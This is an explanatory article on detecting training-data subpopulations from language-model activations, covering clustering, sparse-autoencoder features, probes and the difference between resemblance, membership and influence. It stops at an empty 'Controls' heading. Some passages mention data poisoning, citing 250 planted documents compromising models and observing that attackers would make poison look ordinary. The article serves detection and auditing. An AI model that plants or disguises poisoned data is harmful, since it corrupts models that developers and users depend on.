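# Detecting distinct training-data subpopulations from a model's internal representations

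## Training-data subpopulations and the questions activations might answer

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text. Developers train it on an enormous and varied collection of documents, including court opinions, forum posts, source code, novels and patent filings. A *subpopulation* is a subset of that training data whose members share an attribute, such as their source, the dialect of their writers or the decade they were written. Researchers look for signs of these subsets in a model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes internally while it processes a text. Some want to know how models organize language, while others want to find out what a developer trained on or whether someone planted something in the data.

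### What a training corpus contains

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the composition of a real corpus. Web pages make up 76.1% of its 5.93 trillion tokens, academic PDFs 13.6%, code from GitHub 6.89%, mathematical web pages 2.56%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%. The developers chose these shares, repeating their 137 billion tokens of code about three times on average to reach 409 billion, and using only a little over half of their web text. They also sorted the web pages into 480 bins, by 24 topics and 20 tiers of quality, to control what went into the mix.

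Training data also includes older writing. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) describes an eight-terabyte corpus of openly licensed text from 30 sources, including 40 million pages of US court decisions from the last 365 years, patent documents going back to 1782, and books from before 1929. A model trained on this corpus learns from plenty of nineteenth-century legal prose.

### From documents to weights, and from weights to activations

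Training starts from a network whose weights, its adjustable numbers, are random. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for a model with 1.61 billion weights. A random draw picks the source of the next document. Software joins the documents end to end, with a separator token after each, and cuts the stream into windows of 4,097 tokens. The network computes a probability for every next token in a batch of windows (the forward pass). The software then calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error (the gradient) and adjusts the weights slightly in a direction that reduces it. It repeats this with each new batch. The source's name is used in the draw but is not added to the text, so any difference in how the trained network processes patents and poems comes from their words and how those words are arranged.

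The network itself is a stack of layers. In OPEN-1B each layer takes in one vector $x$ per token and computes

$$h = x + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(x)), \qquad h_{\text{out}} = h + \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(h)).$$

Norm rescales a vector. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. MLP, the feed-forward part, works on each token's vector separately. It uses a nonlinear function to expand the vector into a longer list of numbers, then compresses that list to the original length. Each position in the longer list is a *feed-forward neuron*. The output $h_{\text{out}}$ is the token's *hidden state* at that layer and the input to the next layer. "Activations" means both hidden states and neuron values. The weights stay fixed after training, but the model computes new activations for every text, including texts written long after training.

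A model produces many hidden states for a single text. BERT-base, an older model that many of these studies use, has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers, so a letter of 200 tokens yields 2,400 vectors. (BERT predicts masked words instead of the next one, and its attention also covers later tokens.) Researchers often average over the tokens to get one vector per text. *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models* (Aharoni and Goldberg, 2020) did this for single sentences, using the last layer's hidden states.

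### Defining a subpopulation

A convenient notation comes from Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Understanding Domain Learning in Language Models Through Subpopulation Analysis*. Let $\mathcal{X} = \{x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(n)}\}$ be a set of examples. For each attribute $i$ there is an indicator function $\pi_i$, with $\pi_i(x) = 1$ if $x$ has the attribute and $0$ if it does not. The subpopulation is then

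$$\mathcal{X}|_{\pi_i} = \{x^{(j)} \mid \pi_i(x^{(j)}) = 1\}.$$

In their study the attributes were product categories of Amazon reviews, and they compared a model trained on all five categories with control models trained on one each. Groups may overlap, since a patent from 1850 belongs to a source, a register and a period at once. The attributes that matter in this field include:

- Source: the court decisions within the Common Pile.
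- Register, the variety of language that suits a situation: film subtitles as against legislation. Aharoni and Goldberg worked with both, and subtitles have the personal pronouns and questions of conversation.
- Dialect: web posts in Nigerian English.
- Period: books from before 1929.
- Leaked test set: test sentences that also occur in the training data. Aharoni and Goldberg found such an overlap in a translation dataset that other researchers were already using, and had to build a new split.
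- Poisoned subset: documents that an attacker plants to change the model's behavior. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 of them were enough to compromise models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

The notation is the same for all six, but they differ in how easily a reader can identify them from the text alone. A reader can mostly judge register from the page, but may not be able to tell from the words whether a document came from a particular archive or whether an attacker planted it, because those are facts about its history. For example, the corpus of European Union legislation that Aharoni and Goldberg used contains the line "Viruses and virus-like organisms". Their clustering of BERT's hidden states put this line with the medical texts, which is sensible given its wording, even though it came from a legal source.

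### Three claims about one letter

Suppose a solicitor in York wrote a letter in 1868 about the lease of a mill, and nobody has ever scanned or transcribed it. A researcher types it into a language model and finds that the model's hidden states for the letter are close to those for nineteenth-century court opinions. This finding supports the claim that the letter resembles the opinions, but not that either was in the training data or influenced something the model wrote.

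The attic letter can resemble training documents without being in the training set. The model's weights were learned from other documents full of "the said premises" and "hereinafter", and the same weights process any new text. The letter therefore produces activations like those of similar training documents, even though the model could not have been trained on it. Zhao and colleagues also compared their models on held-out reviews, so the domain structure they measured appears in text outside the training data. Detecting resemblance does not require a language model, since a classifier that counts words could place the letter in its century.

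A claim of membership can be that this letter was in the developer's training data, or that letters of this kind were. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) defines *membership inference* as the attempt to decide whether a single text was in the training data by observing how the model behaves on it. Suppose the corpus included a printed collection containing a twin of the York letter. The twin's activations might look just like those of the attic letter. Researchers have confused the two kinds of claim in practice. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) found that on eight published test sets, classifiers that had no access to the model beat the best reported attacks.

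A cleaner design for studying whole groups holds the text constant and varies the model. In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) fine-tuned one small model separately on 18 datasets, twice each, to produce 36 versions. The datasets covered five domains: medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and stories. Every version then processed the same 200 bland prompts, such as "Describe your morning routine.", and a classifier predicted the version's training domain from summary statistics of its hidden states. The classifier was right 61% of the time on versions whose datasets were not represented in its own training, compared with 20% for guessing. The prompts belong to none of the five domains, so this accuracy can be attributed to the training data rather than to the prompts' wording.

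This is decent evidence that a group can leave a trace in activations, but weaker evidence that activations are needed to find it, because the text the models generated gave 64%. The trace also does not identify individual documents. When Rane trained further versions on fresh samples, most of which overlapped little with the old ones, a classifier still picked out the right dataset for 98% of the versions, which suggests that the trace reflects the dataset's general character. A method like this might show that someone had fine-tuned a model on Victorian legal prose, but it could not show that the twin letter was in the training data. Each of Rane's versions also had its extra training on a single domain, which is a far easier case than a pretraining corpus that mixes dozens.

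Influence is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, define the influence of training example $k$ on a query $q$ as a difference between two models. In slightly simpler notation than theirs, it is

$$\text{Influence}(k \to q) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,B_q(\theta'_k) - B_q(\theta)\,\big].$$

Here $B_q$ measures some behavior on the query, such as the probability of a certain phrase, and $\theta$ are the model's actual weights. The weights $\theta'_k$ are those that training would have produced if example $k$ had been absent or had counted for more. The expectation averages over randomness in training. An influence claim needs to specify both the behavior and the change to training. Li and colleagues found that removing examples and reweighting them can rank the same examples differently, even when the computation is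 exact. *GUDA* (2026), which studies image generators, applies this counterfactual to a whole group missing from training.

Suppose a model drafts a demand for rent that ends "I remain, Sir, your obedient servant", and a letter in its training data ends the same way. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a search tool that finds such word-for-word matches in 4.6 trillion tokens of training data within seconds, and rightly warns against reading a match as a cause of the output. Thousands of other letters close with that formula, so a model trained without the matching letter would very likely still produce it, though a model trained without any nineteenth-century correspondence might not. Because one letter can have almost no influence while its group has a great deal, adding up scores for single examples can mislead. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*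 (2026) points out that such sums discard the interactions between examples.

Influence implies membership, because a text can influence the model by being in the training data only if it was there. No other implication holds between the claims. The attic letter resembles its group without being a member, and a member can be so unlike the rest of its source that its activations would not identify it as part of that source.

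### What each claim requires

Writers on AI auditing usually grade access as black-, grey- or white-box, but they define these terms differently, so it is safer to name the specific access, such as activations or training data. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), grey-box access can include activations, white-box access adds weights, gradients and fine-tuning, and training data fall under a separate category, "outside-the-box". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) draws similar lines and classes training data as information about the model. For Wu and Cao, a grey-box attacker holds part of the training data and a white-box attacker holds all of it. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has logs and prompts but no access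 to the model's internals.

| What the investigator has | What it allows | Bearing on the letter |
|---|---|---|
| The text alone | Comparing its wording and dates with known groups | Resemblance |
| Output probabilities | Checking whether the model predicts the letter unusually well | Indirect evidence of membership |
| Activations | Comparing its hidden states with those of other texts | Resemblance as the network encodes it; indirect evidence of membership |
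| Gradients and candidate training examples | Estimating the effect of giving an example more or less weight | Estimated influence |
| The complete training set | Searching for the letter | Membership |
| The power to retrain | Training again without the letter or its group | Influence |

Anyone can compute activations and gradients for a model whose weights are public. But using gradients requires examples to score, and without the corpus an investigator can only guess which ones to try. For the leading companies' closed models, outside evaluators rarely if ever receive training data or model internals, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Even when a corpus is published, nobody can check that the declared documents were the only ones used, because rounding differs between machines and a rerun of an ordinary recipe ends in slightly different weights. Donaghy and colleagues built OPEN-1B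 to make this check possible, by making each training step reproducible to the last bit on ordinary hardware.

### Tools and scores

A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts an attribute from a hidden state $h$. For two groups, a linear probe computes $w \cdot h + b$ and uses the sign to choose between them. Zhao and colleagues call probes diagnostic classifiers, and note that people who use them take high accuracy as a sign that the activations encode the attribute, an inference with known pitfalls. The *difference-of-means direction* is even simpler to compute, as it is the average activation of one group minus that of another.

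Both need labels. A *sparse autoencoder* does not. It is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features out of a dictionary of thousands or more:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j, \qquad \text{with nearly all } a_j = 0.$$

Each feature $j$ has a fixed direction $d_j$ and a strength $a_j$ that varies with the text. A person or another model reads the passages where a feature is active and proposes a description, such as "archaic legal formulas". The description is a hypothesis about the feature.

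The usual score for a detector is the *AUC*, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that a random positive, such as a letter that was in the training data, scores above a random negative, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It averages over all thresholds, including ones too lax to be useful in practice.

The *true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate* is a more practical measure. It is the share of positives a detector catches when it may wrongly flag only a small share of the negatives, such as 1% or 0.1%. In an archive of 100,000 letters, of which 100 were in the training data, a detector with a false-positive rate of 5% wrongly flags about 5,000 letters. Even if it also catches all 100, they make up only about 2% of the flagged letters. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) argued for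 this measure by citing an attack based on the model's loss that caught 0% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. More recent work such as *LeakBoost* (2026) uses it as the main measure and treats the AUC as supplementary.

Clusterings need other scores. *Purity* is the share of items that belong to the most common true group in their cluster. If one cluster holds 80 court opinions and 20 recipes, and another holds 30 opinions and 70 recipes, purity is 150 out of 200, or 0.75. Putting all 200 texts in one cluster would already give 0.55, so 0.75 is less impressive than it sounds.

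*Normalized mutual information* (NMI) measures how much information the clusters $C$ and the true labels $L$ share. It is commonly defined as $2I(C;L)/(H(C)+H(L))$, where $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy. It ranges from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match, and in the example it is only about 0.19. If each of the 200 texts is put in its own cluster, purity rises to 1, while NMI rises to about 0.23.

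## Finding groups in activations without labels

Purity and NMI compare clusters with labeled groups. Often there are no labels, because the developer keeps the corpus secret or nobody thought of the group in advance. Clustering is then the usual first step. An algorithm groups texts whose activations are close together, and a person works out what the texts in each cluster have in common.

### The procedure

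The investigator first chooses texts. Taking equal numbers from each suspected source makes the scores easy to interpret, but it also makes rare groups look easier to find than they would be in a real corpus. The groups also have to differ in their language. C4 and the web archive Common Crawl do not, because C4 is a filtered subset of Common Crawl. *LLMSurgeon* (2026) estimates what went into a model's training by classifying text the model generates, and treating these two as separate sources cut the accuracy of the estimate from 95.14% to 42.42%.

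The next choice is which layer to use. Aharoni and Goldberg used the last layer and noted that another might work better. *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge* (2025) found that the hidden states of generative models grouped by subject area and varied more in the deeper layers. There is no rule for choosing a layer, so it is sensible to try several and report the results for all of them. Picking the layer whose clusters best match known labels is a mild form of cheating, because the labels have helped choose the clusters.

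The hidden states of each text's tokens then have to be reduced to one vector. In a model that reads from left to right, such as GPT-2, only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole text, which is a good reason to use it alone. *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering* (2024) applied k-means to these last-token states and found that they grouped by task, even though the training never identified the tasks. But the last token may be a question mark or a stray bracket, and the model also uses its hidden state to predict the next word. Averaging the hidden states of all the tokens reduces the influence of any single one.

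Averaging makes long texts harder to tell apart. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) compared texts made by repeating one sentence with texts made by joining different sentences. Both drew closer together as they got longer, but the effect was roughly three times larger when the content changed. The vectors for a novel and a long report may therefore be more alike than those for any two of their pages, so it is safer to split long documents into passages.

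Most researchers then reduce the number of dimensions. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the directions along which the vectors vary most and keeps only the first few. UMAP, a nonlinear alternative, is designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbors. Both make clustering faster and often better. However, PCA can hide the group of interest if that group differs from the rest only along a direction with little variance, because PCA may discard that direction.

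The two standard clustering algorithms are k-means and the Gaussian mixture model. K-means places $k$ centers $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ and assigns each vector $h_i$ to a cluster $c(i)$ so as to minimize

$$\sum_i \lVert h_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2.$$

A Gaussian mixture instead describes the data as a sum of $k$ bell-shaped clouds,

$$p(h) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \pi_j \, \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_j, \Sigma_j),$$

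where $\pi_j$ is the share of cloud $j$ and $\Sigma_j$ its shape. This gives each text a probability of belonging to each cluster. Aharoni and Goldberg preferred it for that reason, since a sentence can belong partly to several domains. Its clouds can also be stretched or differ in size. However, a full $\Sigma_j$ for vectors of 768 numbers has 295,296 distinct entries, so the mixture works best after a reduction in dimensions, while k-means is the simpler choice for raw vectors.

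Other algorithms build clusters by linking nearby points. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) tried to recover 20 languages from the sparse-autoencoder activations of 10,000 prompts, and these algorithms did better than ones that divide the whole space at once.

The investigator also has to choose the number of clusters, $k$. One common method uses the *silhouette score*. For one text, let $a$ be its average distance to the others in its cluster and $b$ its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, and the investigator picks the $k$ with the highest average score. It is safer to try several values of $k$ and check which findings hold across them. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026), which used text embeddings to group employment data, tried seven values of $k$ from 2 to 10 and compared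 each result with random groups of the same sizes. The ranking of the best text methods changed with $k$, but every method stayed well above chance.

If some labels exist, the investigator can score the clusters against them. Suppose cluster A holds 40 legal and 10 medical sentences, and cluster B holds 35 medical and 15 legal. Purity, the share of sentences that carry their cluster's majority label, is 75%, compared with 55% if all the sentences were in one cluster. The *adjusted Rand index* measures how often the clusters and the labels agree on whether two texts belong together, corrected for chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match, and only 0.24 in this example.

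The last step is to read the sentences that don't fit their cluster, here the 10 medical sentences in cluster A and the 15 legal ones in cluster B. Reading them is the quickest way to find out what property actually separates the clusters.

### Five sources in BERT and GPT-2

Aharoni and Goldberg used this procedure in 2020, when BERT and GPT-2 were current models. They took 2,000 sentences from each of five sources: film subtitles, European Medicines Agency documents, European Union legislation, Koran translations, and software manuals. They fitted Gaussian mixtures to the averaged hidden states, with and without PCA. For comparison, they used word2vec, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context, and latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a *topic model* that finds words that tend to occur in the same texts.

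| Representation | Purity, 5 clusters | 10 clusters | 15 clusters | 5 clusters without PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 87.66% | 88.02% | 88.37% | 85.74% |
| GPT-2 | 70.30% | 84.76% | 82.56% | 37.82% |
| word2vec | 53.65% | 68.14% | 73.44% | 45.93% |
| Topic model (LDA) | 24.31% | 26.73% | 30.79% | not applicable |

With five groups of equal size, purity cannot fall below 20%, so the topic model's 24% means it found almost none of the group structure. But it is a weak baseline, because it was trained only on these 10,000 sentences, while the other methods were pretrained on huge corpora. Word2vec, which reached 73% with 15 clusters, is a fairer measure of how well vocabulary alone can separate the groups. BERT's 88% is still higher, but its advantage is smaller than the comparison with the topic model suggests.

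GPT-2's row shows that a low score can come from the clustering setup even when the activations do separate the groups. With the same sentences and the same layer, purity was 38% or 85% depending on PCA and the number of clusters. Someone who had run GPT-2 only once, without PCA, would have wrongly concluded that it barely separates legislation from film dialogue. Aharoni and Goldberg suggested that BERT did better because each of its hidden states can use the whole sentence, and that may well be part of the reason.

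The sentences that BERT-base's five clusters grouped with a different source were short, averaging 11.62 tokens against 20.5 for the corpus. The software cluster had the most, 597, of which 340 contained numbers, such as "34% 25% 34%" from a medical document. The subtitles cluster had 372, of which 61% contained a personal pronoun or a question mark, compared with 40% of sentences overall. One example is "What is Avonex?", which came from a medical text but is phrased like conversation. The film line "Oxygen supply at 50%." went to the medical cluster.

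Only some of these are failures. A line of percentages contains too little information for anyone to place it. A line of dialogue about an oxygen supply does resemble medical text, and its source label describes it poorly. Aharoni and Goldberg concluded that defining a domain by its source is too simple, and that clusters might define domains better. This makes sense for their purpose of choosing training sentences for a translation system. It is less helpful to someone investigating training data, because they are trying to identify the source.

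Datasets also have their own conventions, such as a heading style or a fixed opening phrase, which can make them easy to recognize even if their subject matter is ordinary. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) recovered five domains of prompts by running k-means on sentence embeddings, without labels. But when the survey tested classifiers on datasets they had not been trained on, scores dropped sharply, which indicates that some of the earlier success came from the conventions of particular datasets.

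### Subclasses inside a labeled class

Sometimes labels exist but are too coarse. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) studied *hidden stratification*, in which a labeled class contains unlabeled subclasses and a model does much worse on some of them. Its method, tested on images, first trains an ordinary classifier on the coarse labels, then clusters the activations just before the output, separately for each class. Finally, it trains a new classifier to do as well as possible on whichever cluster it handles worst.

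This can work because the classifier's answer depends only on those activations. If two subclasses had the same distribution of activations, the classifier would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore means that their activations differ, and a larger gap means they are easier to separate. If the classifier is as accurate on one subclass as on the others, that subclass may not be separable from them.

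One of their datasets contained photographs of skin lesions labeled "benign" or "malignant". About half of the benign photographs show a brightly colored patch, which makes them very easy to classify. The clusters separated photographs with a patch from those without one more than 99% of the time. The classifier's AUC was 0.957 overall, 0.922 for benign lesions without a patch and 0.875 for those that had needed a biopsy, so the overall figure overstated its performance on the harder cases. According to the metadata, the photographs with patches were exactly the ones from a single repository. In this case a cluster in the activations did correspond to one source of the training data, although anybody looking at the photographs could also have seen the patch.

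Rare subclasses were harder to find. Sohoni and colleagues found by visual inspection that plain k-means and Gaussian mixtures often missed small clusters, even when these were well separated from the rest. They then split every cluster into five and kept a piece only if it had a better silhouette score than before and was not tiny. This helped, but the results were still rough. In a set of bird photographs, water birds on land made up 5% of their class. The best cluster contained about 91% of them, but they made up only about 19% of that cluster.

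Choosing the representation automatically by silhouette score would also have selected the wrong one in one case. On photographs of faces, activations from a large pretrained image network scored worse than those from the classifier under study, but the pretrained network's clusters matched the true subclasses much better.

Later work often takes its features from a separate network. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) fits a Gaussian mixture to features from CLIP, a general image model, combined with the predictions of the classifier under study. It doesn't use the true labels, so it can run on unlabeled images after the classifier is deployed. This makes it practical for finding failures, but the clusters depend heavily on how CLIP encodes the images, so they are weak evidence about what the classifier itself learned from its training data.

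### Giving clusters a readable description

A cluster of hidden states has no name, and someone has to read samples to guess at one. The features of a sparse autoencoder usually come with descriptions, so a cluster of features can describe itself to some extent. Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, used this to build what they call mechanistic topic models. They ran documents through Gemma 2-9B, a model from Google, and computed the strength $\alpha_i$ of each feature $i$ on the hidden state $a_{d,j}$ of every token $j$ in document $d$. They then counted the tokens on which the feature was strong:

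$$\tilde{c}_{d,i} = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\{\alpha_i(a_{d,j}) > q_i\}.$$

The threshold $q_i$ is the 80th percentile of that feature's nonzero strengths, so a feature that is often weakly active does not dominate the counts. Another language model removes features that look spurious or merely grammatical. LDA can then run on the remaining feature counts for each document in place of the usual word counts. Each topic is a set of weights over features, and the descriptions of the most heavily weighted features describe the topic. A language model can condense these descriptions into a sentence.

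Their example is Phillis Wheatley's poem "On Being Brought from Africa to America". Ordinary LDA and the mechanistic version both gave it a religious topic. LDA's other topics were broad poetic themes, while the mechanistic version added one on history and civic life and one on race and cultural identity.

To compare methods more widely, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge which of two sets of topics better described a document. Across eight collections and two styles of description, a mechanistic model came first in 14 of the 16 combinations. The main exception was a collection of bills before the US Congress, where GPT-4.1 preferred the word-based models' precise keywords to lists of feature descriptions. On two of the collections, 68 people ranked the methods in much the same order as GPT-4.1 did.

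They also checked whether the mechanistic topics were new or similar to those from ordinary LDA. On the bills and on Wikipedia articles, over 70% of them had a correlation of at least 0.5 with an LDA topic, but on poems and short emotional comments almost none did. So counting words may work just as well for finding groups that differ in subject matter, and activations are more likely to help when groups differ in style or tone. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) treats the training of the autoencoder itself as a kind of topic modeling.

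The same features can be used to compare two datasets. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran texts through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of about 61,500 features with descriptions were active anywhere in each text. The descriptions of the features whose frequencies differ most between two datasets show how the datasets differ. Comparing the texts inside a cluster with those outside it describes the cluster in the same way. *LatentDiff* (2026) applies a related method to collections of millions of images.

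Jiang and colleagues also looked for pairs of features that occur together more often than their descriptions would suggest. In 5,000 documents from the Pile, an open training corpus, they found that features for questions and answers occurred with features for software in discussions like those on Stack Exchange, and that biographical features occurred with features for category labels in Wikipedia articles. Stack Exchange and Wikipedia are both major sources of the Pile, so the method found traces of two real subpopulations without source labels.

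Jiang and colleagues' most interesting case concerns Tulu-3, an open model whose fine-tuning data is public. In 10,000 examples of that data, features for mathematics and lists in the prompts correlated with a feature for "hope" in the responses. The cause was a set of mathematics answers containing the phrase "I hope it is correct". When they prompted Tulu-3 itself, it wrote the phrase too, even on some programming questions that had several parts and a named character. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same base model, never did. This is fairly good evidence that the data influenced Tulu-3. The features suggested the hypothesis, but the evidence came from having the training data and then testing the trained model.

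All of these comparisons use the Llama model only to encode the texts, which need not be in its training data. The results describe the texts as Llama encodes them. They also depend on which features the autoencoder learned, so a dialect or period with no feature of its own could easily go unnoticed.

### The strongest variation wins

Clustering algorithms separate activations by whatever makes them differ most, which may be unrelated to the group someone is looking for. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* by asking the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla about the sentiment of film reviews. K-means with two clusters separated positive reviews from negative ones well. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, k-means separated the prompts by that word instead, and its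 accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, or chance. Sentiment was still visible in a plot of the activations, but less prominent. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the clusters followed her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes clustering to fix this. The method groups the activations by their most prominent difference, rescales each cluster separately to remove that difference, and then looks for the next most prominent one. The rescaling may also remove the feature of interest.

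Text length is a less obvious factor that can mislead clustering. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) made two versions of each of 20,000 Reddit comments, one with the first 10 words and one with the first 150. They averaged the hidden states of the language model DeBERTa over each text. The average cosine similarity between comments, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.904 for the short versions and 0.968 for the long ones. After they subtracted the overall mean, very short and very long comments occupied separate regions. Clustering such data could easily produce a "short" group and a "long" group, which someone might mistake for two communities.

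An earlier study by Liu had found that conservative comments became more alike after late 2022. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, the replacements reproduced 81% of the apparent difference between conservatives and liberals. The same check can test whether clusters reflect text length. Cutting all texts to equal length is simpler, and would have been worth doing for the short texts that didn't fit their clusters in Aharoni and Goldberg's study.

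Source and topic also interfere with each other in clustering. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) wanted to cluster summaries of congressional bills and newspaper articles by policy topic, regardless of source. They used a linear projection to remove everything in the embeddings that a linear classifier could use to tell the sources apart. With one embedding model, this raised purity for the 21 topics from 0.380 to 0.549. Someone looking for sources could instead remove topic and check whether the sources still separate. Both methods need labels for what is removed. And because source and topic are correlated (court opinions are mostly about law), removing one also removes some of the other.

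Clustering the same texts by activations and by words can produce different groups. In *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) had eight models each solve 3,800 mathematics problems and clustered measurements of their activations. They called a cluster topic-pure if more than 70% of it came from one topic, such as algebra. Only 36.9% of the activation clusters were topic-pure, compared with 81.8% of clusters based on the words of the same solutions. More than half of the topic-pure activation clusters came from a dataset with only one topic label, where every cluster is automatically topic-pure. The activation clusters instead corresponded to solution methods, such as checking cases one by one. Asking for a different method often moved a solution to another cluster, while rewording the problem usually did not.

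These results don't fully support the paper's title. Goudarzi and colleagues recorded the size of the activations and gradients in each part of the network, and did not cluster the hidden states themselves. Both measures discard the direction of a hidden state, which may well carry information about topic. Their test against random partitions is also lenient, because k-means looks for compact clusters and would beat a random partition even on points with no group structure. The experiment with changed instructions is better evidence.

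Jiang and colleagues grouped the same 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems in two sensible ways. Ordinary embeddings grouped them by content, such as money or travel times. When the researchers kept only features whose descriptions concerned reasoning, the groups followed the style of explanation, separating solutions that used "First" and "Then" from those that used "so" and "since". *Agentic Clustering* (2026) says that clustering has "no single right answer". If clustering doesn't find dialects, for instance, that may only mean that topics were more prominent.

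K-means also tends to miss small groups because it minimizes the total squared distance from texts to their cluster centers. Suppose 20 of 10,000 texts form a tight group at distance $D$ from the center of the rest, and k-means is run with two clusters. Giving the 20 texts their own cluster reduces the total by about $20D^2$. Cutting the large cloud in half across its widest direction, where its standard deviation is $\sigma$, reduces it by about $0.64 \times 10{,}000\,\sigma^2$ if the cloud is Gaussian. Isolating the small group is therefore the better split only if $D$ is more than about $18\sigma$, a very large separation. More clusters help, but the algorithm may use many of them to divide the large cloud before it isolates the small group. High purity doesn't show that the group was found, because a single cluster holding all 10,000 texts would score 99.8%.

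Searching for unusual combinations of features can work better than measuring distances. Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with an odd pairing, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 documents from the Pile. Their search for features that occur together recovered the pairing, while a language model that read the documents found it only when they were presented in certain orders. The search also worked in a corpus of 10,000 texts. But those pairings were deliberately strange, and an attacker who plants examples in training data has good reason to make them look ordinary.

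## Testing a known distinction with probes, controls and ablations

Clustering can miss a group when something else varies more. An investigator who already has a distinction in mind, such as legal versus private letters, can label some examples and train a probe to tell them apart. Probes often reach high accuracy, but it is hard to work out why. The two kinds of letter may simply use different words, or the test letters may be too similar to the training letters. A probe can do surprisingly well even on the representations of a network with random weights.

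### Fitting a probe

The investigator runs each letter through the model and averages its hidden states at one layer into a vector $h_i$. The label $y_i$ is 1 for a legal letter and 0 for a private one. A logistic probe turns a weighted sum of the vector's entries into a probability,

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h_i + b)}},$$

so a sum of 0 gives 0.5 and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. Software then finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimize

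$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The first part penalizes confident mistakes. The last term keeps the weights small. Without it, the probe could fit almost any labels when a hidden state has more entries than there are letters, which is often the case. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines this probe as scoring every token and averaging the scores. Averaging the hidden states first gives the same result because the score is linear.

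The difference-of-means alternative needs no fitting. With $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ as the average vectors of the two groups, it sets

$$w = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad b = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, w \cdot (\mu_1 + \mu_0),$$

which puts the boundary halfway between the averages. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) uses a close relative that compares a text's cosine similarity to each average. Methods like this are attractive when labels are scarce, but they ignore how much each dimension varies within a group. Suppose the groups differ by 1 in a dimension with a standard deviation of 0.1, and by 2 in an independent dimension with a standard deviation of 10. The difference of means gives more weight to the noisy dimension and separates the groups by only a quarter of a standard deviation. The quiet dimension alone would separate them by ten.

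*Linear discriminant analysis* corrects for this by using $w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the groups. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of it with logistic probes on eight tasks, and the accuracies differed by at most 0.03 at the early checkpoint tested. The choice of test set usually matters more than the choice between these methods.

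As with clustering, picking the layer with the best score inflates the results. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids this with nested cross-validation, which picks the layer for each held-out part of the data using only the remaining parts.

### Keeping the test texts separate

A probe can score well because the test set overlaps with the training set. Passages from the same novel, for example, share character names. A probe trained to separate legal letters from private ones may learn the solicitors' phrasing if only three of them wrote all the legal letters, or a printed line if every private letter begins with it. It may also rely on the names of places and people. If "Rochdale" appears only in leases in the training set, the probe will tend to label the next letter from Rochdale legal, even if it is about a wedding. The remedy is to keep all texts that share a document, author, template or prominent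 name on the same side of the split.

He and colleagues measured the effect of such overlap on single words. They trained probes to predict a word's category, such as nouns for animals, from the vector the model uses to score that word as a possible next token. Under a random split, 37% of the test words in the target category had a variant in the training set, such as "Dog" for "dog". When they kept all variants of a word on the same side of the split, the median accuracy at the end of the model's training fell from 0.874 to 0.841. One small category, with 24 tokens from 14 distinct words, fell to exactly chance, which showed that its apparent success had come entirely from variants.

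If all the legal letters come from one archive and all the private ones from another, the probe may be detecting differences in how the archives transcribed them. No train-test split can rule this out, so the only way to find out is to get letters of both kinds from a third archive.

### Controls

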